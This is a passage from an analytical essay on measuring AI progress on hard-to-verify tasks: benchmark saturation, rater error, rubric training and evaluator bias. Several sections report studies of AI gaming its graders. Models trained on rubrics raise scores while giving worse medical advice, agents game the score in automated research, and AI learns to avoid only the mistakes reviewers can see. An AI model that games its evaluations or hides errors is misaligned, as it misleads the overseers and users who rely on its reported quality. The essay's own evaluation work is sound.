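AI companies can also track how well agents do the work that staff give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks delegated by staff that would take a person two to four hours. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more verifiable.

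Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing. For the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time, estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend.

Such large ratios are good evidence that benchmark scores overstate what agents can do at work. They are weaker evidence about verifiability, because a colleague's request may also depend on unwritten context. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. Staff also choose which tasks to delegate, and if they delegate harder tasks of the same length as they come to trust the agents, the internal figure will grow more slowly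 than the agents' ability.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This was a single round of tests, so it doesn't show whether AI is catching up.

METR has some evidence that models are improving at work that is hard to check. It updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

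Those two findings are hard to reconcile unless METR sets a lower bar than usefulness. If so, a count of useful designs would have stayed at zero all year while the designs got better. Suppose a useful design has to meet ten requirements, and models go from meeting three to meeting nine. A yes-or-no verdict would show no progress, then a sudden jump when models met the tenth.

### Judging arguments

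The longest steady trend on unverifiable questions comes from the Conceptual Reasoning Index, in which Cooper and colleagues combine three tests. LMCA, their test of how well models rate arguments, counts for 60%. ACCoRD counts for 20% and checks whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model is inconsistent if it thinks two claims are more likely to both be true than the first alone. DTBench makes up the other 20%, with 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of them about choices that someone else can predict.

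The scores of leading models have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening by August 2026. Anthropic's Opus 5 then had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of 2.1 points either way. Since the estimated maximum on LMCA is 85, Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling at about 91:

ceiling = 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Parts of the index are fairly easy to verify, so not all of its rise counts as progress on unverifiable tasks. Logic settles whether two probabilities conflict, and DTBench has an answer key that one specialist wrote and another validated. Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, which leaves little room to show further improvement. If Opus 5 did about as well, its average on the other two tests was only about 68, against a ceiling of 89.

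Still, LMCA scores have been rising, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that they will start to saturate around August 2027. This is fairly strong evidence that models are getting better at rating arguments as these experts do. It is weaker evidence that training on verifiable tasks carries over to unverifiable ones, because developers may also have trained models on philosophical arguments directly. In METR's November update, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

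### Judging proposals

Scores on *TASTE* have shown no such rise. The models that Baig and colleagues tested in August 2026 did little better than chance on average. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

*TASTE* is too small to detect modest improvements, but it is more likely to detect large ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% at picking the preferred proposal would almost never score as low as 50%, so the newer models are probably still well short of the 77% that Baig and colleagues estimate for human researchers.

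A model that scored clearly below chance would be responding to something real in the proposals but preferring the opposite of what the researchers preferred, so reversing its choices would give a better-than-chance judge. This could happen if the model valued a close answer to the question over novelty, as the August models seemed to do. But a score would have to be below about 40% to rule out bad luck.

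One likely reason models improve at judging arguments but not proposals is that a careful reader can often find the flaw in an argument from the text alone, as with the critique that mistook Aunt Dahlia's belief for a moral claim. The *TASTE* researchers also had to predict which experiments would work and decide how much weight to give novelty. Skill at proofs should help more with finding flaws than with either of those judgments. The two tests also rely on small and different groups of raters, so some of the contrast may come from whose opinions the models had to match.

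### Designs and questions

SnyderBench, in which Hall and Myers compared AI proposals with papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, shows a similar contrast within a single task. For each pair, graders chose which design would more convincingly answer its own research question and which proposal would teach us more about something important in American politics.

The models' designs improved greatly over time. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often just compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states differ in many other ways. Models from 2026 looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance determines where a policy applies. Almost all of the leading 2026 models beat Snyder, though they had some help with style because they had seen summaries of 22 of his papers as examples. This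 fits with TasteVal, in which Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model now designs experiments better than human experts.

Most models still lost to Snyder on the importance of the question, about which the human graders did not consistently agree. But graders can share a general preference without agreeing on particular pairs. If each grader prefers Snyder's question in a random 65% of pairs, two graders will agree on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of pairs. This is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0, even though Snyder's questions clearly win over many pairs. If the human graders behaved like this, a model could still improve by learning what they generally liked.

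Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person thought of it. This preference can't easily explain the results of a blind comparison, unless the graders could often tell which proposals came from AI. It could matter outside the test, where readers usually know who asked the question.

### Why the trends don't fit on one scale

These results use different units and have different reference points:

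| What graders judge | Unit | Whose judgement sets the standard | Reference point | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Share good enough to merge | Software maintainers | Unknown for human code | Up, by an uncertain amount |
| Conceptual reasoning | Index from 0 to 100 | Mainly one researcher, plus logic and an answer key | Ceiling of about 91 | Steadily up |
| Choice between safety proposals | Share of 92 pairs | Six researchers | About 77% for humans | No clear change |
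| Design of political studies | Share of comparisons won | PhD candidates and AI graders | 50% for equality with Snyder | Up, now mostly above Snyder |
| Importance of political questions | Share of comparisons won | PhD candidates and AI graders | 50% for equality with Snyder | Still mostly below Snyder |
| Design of AI evaluations | Rating against a bar | METR staff | METR's bar | Up within a year |

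It's tempting to compare rates of progress anyway. The time horizon grows exponentially and the Conceptual Reasoning Index only linearly, so conceptual reasoning might seem to be falling behind. As with TasteVal's two multipliers, though, the pace depends on the unit, and the same progress can look exponential in one and roughly linear in another. Suppose a model with a time horizon of h hours completes a task that takes a person t hours with probability h / (h + t). Its success rate on eight-hour tasks then changes like this:

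| Month | Time horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 20% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 33% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 67% |

Both columns describe the same models, but the time horizon doubles at every step while the success rate rises by 9 to 17 percentage points. If one researcher published time horizons for coding and another published success rates for philosophy, readers could easily conclude that AI was lagging in philosophy.

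Equal increases on a single scale can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that claims about how much AI has improved need a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. No measure of AI capability has that property. An evaluator can usually say that a later model did better than an earlier one on the same test, but can't calculate the difference between progress in coding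 and progress in philosophy.

Better data would show more clearly whether AI is catching up in each domain. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests entering AI work where people already judge each other, such as law reviews and short-story contests. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. AI work can then be compared with human work graded by the same judges. To measure a trend, the judges would also have to grade work by older and newer models together, without knowing which is which, because their standards may change from year to year.

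## What a closing gap would demonstrate

Suppose that in a few years the leading models score about 90% on both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. This could mean that AI judges research as well as it writes code, but there are other possible explanations, and several could be true at once. Models may have learned what raters like. Scores on the verifiable tests may have reached their maximum, so that only the unverifiable scores could still rise. Evaluators may have kept only the cases that experts agree on, or written rubrics that turned the task into one that anyone can check. The raters may even have picked up their standards from AI.

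### Equal ability, unequal scores

A model that is equally good at both kinds of task would usually not get equal scores. On the benchmark that Baig and colleagues built, other researchers agree with the labels about 77% of the time, which implies that about 13% of the labels are wrong if raters err independently. Take a model that picks the better of two options 90% of the time on every kind of task. With a sound answer key it scores 90%. Against the raters' labels, it gets a mark whenever it and the label are both right or both wrong:

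0.9 × 0.867 + 0.1 × 0.133 = 0.79

The gap of 11 points comes entirely from the labels. It also grows as the model improves:

| True accuracy on both kinds of task | Score with a sound answer key | Score against the labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| 75% | 75% | 68% | 7 |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| 100% | 100% | 87% | 13 |

An evaluator who saw only the scores would conclude that judgement was falling behind, although both abilities had improved at the same rate. If the evaluator has a good estimate of the label error, there is a simple correction:

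true accuracy = (score − label error) / (1 − 2 × label error)

The correction works only for choices between two options, and only if the raters' errors are independent.

Even a model that is always right should score only about 87%, so a score well above that would suggest that the model is predicting some of the labels' mistakes. It can do that only if the mistakes follow a pattern.

### Better scores without better judgement

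Mistakes follow a pattern when raters share a bias. Suppose the raters all give the same wrong answer on 20% of items and the right answer on the rest. They agree perfectly, so the labels look excellent.

| Model | Right where raters are right | Right where raters are wrong | Right overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| The same model after learning only the raters' mistakes | 75% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
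| Perfect imitator | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

If the early model's score on verifiable tasks stays at 90% while it learns the raters' mistakes, its gap shrinks from 25 points to 10 even though its judgement gets worse.

The perfect imitator is right more often than the early model, and it might satisfy a hospital that wanted a second opinion as good as its own doctors'. But it can never be right more often than the raters.

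### When the tests change

The gap can also close because the verifiable score is already near its maximum. Suppose a model family improves from 96% to 98% on a coding test and from 60% to 75% on judging proposals. The gap falls from 36 points to 23. On a harder coding test, the same models might have improved from 20% to 70%. Judgement would have started 40 points ahead and ended only 5 ahead, so coding would appear to be catching up.

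Verifiable tests do saturate like this. In a podcast, Epoch AI's benchmarking team estimates that GPQA, a set of hard science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years. The team also discusses MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. AI had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. Greg Burnham, who leads the team, argues that a saturated test is still informative because it shows that AI can do the tasks in it. That seems right, but such a test can't show how fast AI is still improving.

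MirrorCode can respond by using bigger programs. It is harder to make a test of judgement more difficult, because the proposals that are hardest to compare are often the ones that experts disagree about. Evaluators are more likely to remove the difficult cases. Baig and colleagues raised agreement from 53% to 68% with discussion and a confidence filter, and then to 77% by also requiring a clear difference in scores. If all the raters were equally accurate and erred independently, the share of wrong labels would have fallen from 38% to 20% and then to 13%. A model that was right 80% of the time would then have scored 57%, 68% and 72% on the three sets of labels, even though it had not improved. The increase would probably be larger in practice, since clear cases are easier.

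The filters are reasonable for a single benchmark, but comparing an old model's score on unfiltered labels with a new model's score on filtered ones is misleading. The filtered benchmark may also cover much less of the task. In the software benchmarks that He and colleagues re-analysed, more than a third of the items fell short of high agreement on every criterion.

A change in the raters would be harder to notice. People who read AI-written proposals every day may start to expect their structure, length and tone, and mark down work that lacks them. AI scores would then rise even if the proposals stayed the same. There seems to be no direct evidence of this yet.

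Replacing human raters with AI judges could have a similar effect, and there is some evidence for this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that on one public test, the errors of leading AI judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42 on average) as those of two Gemini judges (0.40). *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used AI judges to find the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. Two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the older GPT-5.5 or o3. One pair tended to pick an early step and the other a late one. If an evaluator changes judges from one year to the next, some of the change in scores may come from the new judge.

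### Training on rubrics

Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to test them, which matters for what a closing gap would demonstrate. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn reference answers into rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same for science. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini marked them against the rubric, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. In one version, the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that an answer earned, which is similar to how HealthBench scores answers.

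Another version did best. In that one GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. Compared with training on marks that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. (Both figures are relative, not percentage points.)

The smaller gain, on GPQA, is better evidence of real improvement because GPQA questions have correct answers. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the final test, so the model could have gained partly by learning which flaws that judge misses.

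Gunjal and colleagues point out that grading a verifiable task is the same as using a one-criterion rubric, which checks whether the answer matches the key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based methods, explains that splitting quality into criteria makes it practical to check. This is useful for training, but if evaluators grade unverifiable tasks by checklist, a closing gap may show only that AI has become good at the parts that fit on a checklist.

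Checklists have a maximum score too. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubrics got full marks on all eight of its answers for 41.2% of prompts. Some of those answers were presumably better than others, but the rubric scores no longer distinguished them.

### Higher scores, worse answers

A team including several of the same researchers later tested whether rubric training improves answers or only scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different companies then checked the results.

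With the weak judge, scores rose quickly, but much of the rise was false. Early in training on medical questions, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly counted as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. For example, the judge would accept an answer that covered only one of two required points. With the strong judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

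A better judge therefore fixed much of this problem, but not all of it. On 85.8% of medical prompts, checkers using the rubric preferred the answer from the model trained with the strong judge. Without the rubric, the same checkers preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

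The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% to being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger effect on HealthBench itself. Rubric training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria, which physicians had agreed on and the training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text.

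The rubric rewarded this because each criterion earned a fixed number of points. A reminder to drink water could therefore make up for a wrong decision about how urgent the case was. To show this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Even a harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point.

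Both studies used AI models to apply the criteria or compare the answers, and those models could be biased. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues that a fixed bias can't make one judge's scores fall while another's rise. That holds if the judge is equally harsh on everything, but a judge that dislikes long answers would give lower scores as training made answers longer, even if the advice was just as good. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* partly addresses this, because shortening the answers by 42% didn't improve their score on the physicians' criteria.

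The damage also depended on the subject. In writing and dialogue, AI judges without a rubric mostly preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and another preferred it in 90%. These are small models with automatically written rubrics, and large developers may do better. The results still show that a model's HealthBench score can rise while its medical advice gets worse by standards that physicians wrote.

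### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Human graders would have noticed an 11,000-character reply to a worried parent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, deals more with mistakes that human graders don't notice. It discusses plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. They call much of this work hard to supervise, meaning that there are no clear criteria and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

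Their central argument is that if people reward research that looks correct to them, AI learns to avoid the mistakes those people can see. Suppose that 20 of every 100 research reports contain a serious mistake, and reviewers would catch 15 of these. Training on the reviewers' verdicts might eliminate all 15. Reviewers would then approve every report, up from 85 in 100, although five would still contain a serious mistake.

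In this example the reports have improved. But reviewers used to catch three-quarters of the bad reports and now catch none. If training had also doubled the number of hidden mistakes from five to ten, the reviewers would still approve everything. A perfect approval rate is therefore weak evidence about the errors that remain.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why AI mistakes may be harder to catch than human ones. An AI may make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, it could name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The same model may also write many reports that share a flaw, and ten studies that rest on one mistaken assumption look like much stronger evidence than they are.

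Science usually recovers from such mistakes because someone later runs an experiment that exposes them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think AI safety can't rely on later correction, since developers might release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

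This is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch. The argument is also weaker for tasks that people judge well even without an answer key, among which Bowkis and colleagues include ordinary writing. For research that is hard to supervise, though, approval would rise whether AI had stopped making mistakes or had only stopped making visible ones.

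### The case that judgement carries over

But there is also good evidence that rubric training can produce answers that human experts like, not just AI judges. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after rubric training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average mark of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the plans from before training. However, nobody had carried out the plans, and ideas can look better than they are before they are tested.

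The strongest case comes from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, which trained a judge to predict which of two papers had more citations. If the judge had only memorised which topics were popular, it should have done badly on other kinds of test. The table shows the results for the larger of two recent models.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
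| Citations, papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in all fields, after training on computer science only | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Peer review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge also improved by at least eight points on pairs of papers linked to the same researcher, so it didn't just learn to recognise famous names.

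Some of the gains may come from the judge answering more consistently rather than judging better. It saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. More importantly, citations, review scores and online attention all measure how people received a paper. The results are strong evidence that a model can learn a field's taste and apply it to new work, but they don't show that it can tell when the field is wrong.

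Gong and colleagues' results fit this reading. They trained models to predict which tier of journal had published an idea, and training a model on the correct labels worked better than training it to reason to an answer. GPT-5.5 was also no more accurate in any of their eight fields when it reasoned at length. Reasoning usually helps a great deal with coding and maths, and it should have helped here too if models were working out which ideas were good. It may not help much with learning a field's habits.

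A different argument is that a model can become better than its teachers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested this by training a stronger model on a weaker model's flawed labels. They measured how much of the lost performance the stronger model recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

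If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student who scores 79.4% has recovered 97% of the gap. AI agents recovered that share on a set of chat preferences, after two of the researchers had recovered 23% by tuning existing methods for a week. Flawed labels therefore don't have to limit what a model learns from them.

But the agents found their method by submitting attempts and seeing how they scored against the correct labels. On an unverifiable task, nobody could give them those scores. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best methods on a production model, it gained only half a point, which could be chance. The agents also found ways to game the score.

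In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents train small models to avoid ten faults, such as deception and flattery, by raising scores on three to five benchmarks per fault. For each fault, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. The paper itself, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Still, the results suggest that a model trained on several groups of raters with different biases would be less likely to learn the biases of any one group.

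### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't, or at least predicts it more strongly.

| Explanation for the closing gap | Observation that would favour it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement really improved | Newer models predict delayed outcomes better, and fresh raters from another school also see improvement | Outcomes such as citations partly measure popularity |
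| Models learned what raters like | Scores rise with the usual raters but hardly at all with fresh raters from another school | Both schools may share a bias |
| Verifiable tests hit their maximum | The gap reopens on harder verifiable tasks | The harder tasks may require different skills |
| Benchmarks kept only agreed cases | Scores stay flat on contested items when evaluators score these separately | Selecting items by disagreement lowers the human baseline |
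| Rubrics made the task checkable | Planting a serious flaw that the rubric doesn't cover barely changes the score | Experts may not agree that the flaw is serious |
| Raters picked up AI's standards | In repeat ratings, the same raters now score old AI work higher than they used to | Raters may have become more lenient about everything |

With fresh raters, evaluators should look at how much scores change, not how high they are. Suppose a model family's score rises from 60% to 77% with the original raters. If it rises from 50% to 52% with raters from another school, the family has probably learned the first group's preferences. If it rises from 50% to 65%, the family has probably improved at something both schools value, even though the second group still rates it lower. AI judges are a poor choice of fresh raters because they share many errors.

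Evaluators don't always have to wait for delayed outcomes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. An evaluator could give the model the early notes from such a project and ask which of two experiments turned out to be informative. This mainly tests the model's factual predictions, not how it weighs novelty against importance.

Evaluators can plant flaws to test both the grading and the model's judgement. To test the grading, they delete the key advice from a good answer and check whether the score falls. To test the model, they insert a fatal problem into one of two proposals and check whether the model changes its preference. They should also make harmless edits of the same size, because a judge that reacts to every change would otherwise seem to be detecting the flaws.

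One group of raters should pick the contested items, and another should provide the human baseline. He and colleagues did this with six raters of commit messages, averaging the results over all 20 ways of choosing which three raters pick the items. This split isn't possible in a benchmark with only one or two raters per item.

Repeat ratings should include old human work beside the old AI work. If raters now score both half a point higher, they have become more lenient. If they score only the AI work higher, their taste has probably moved towards it. Raters in 2028 can re-grade work from 2026 only if evaluators have kept the outputs, the original scores and the raters' contact details.
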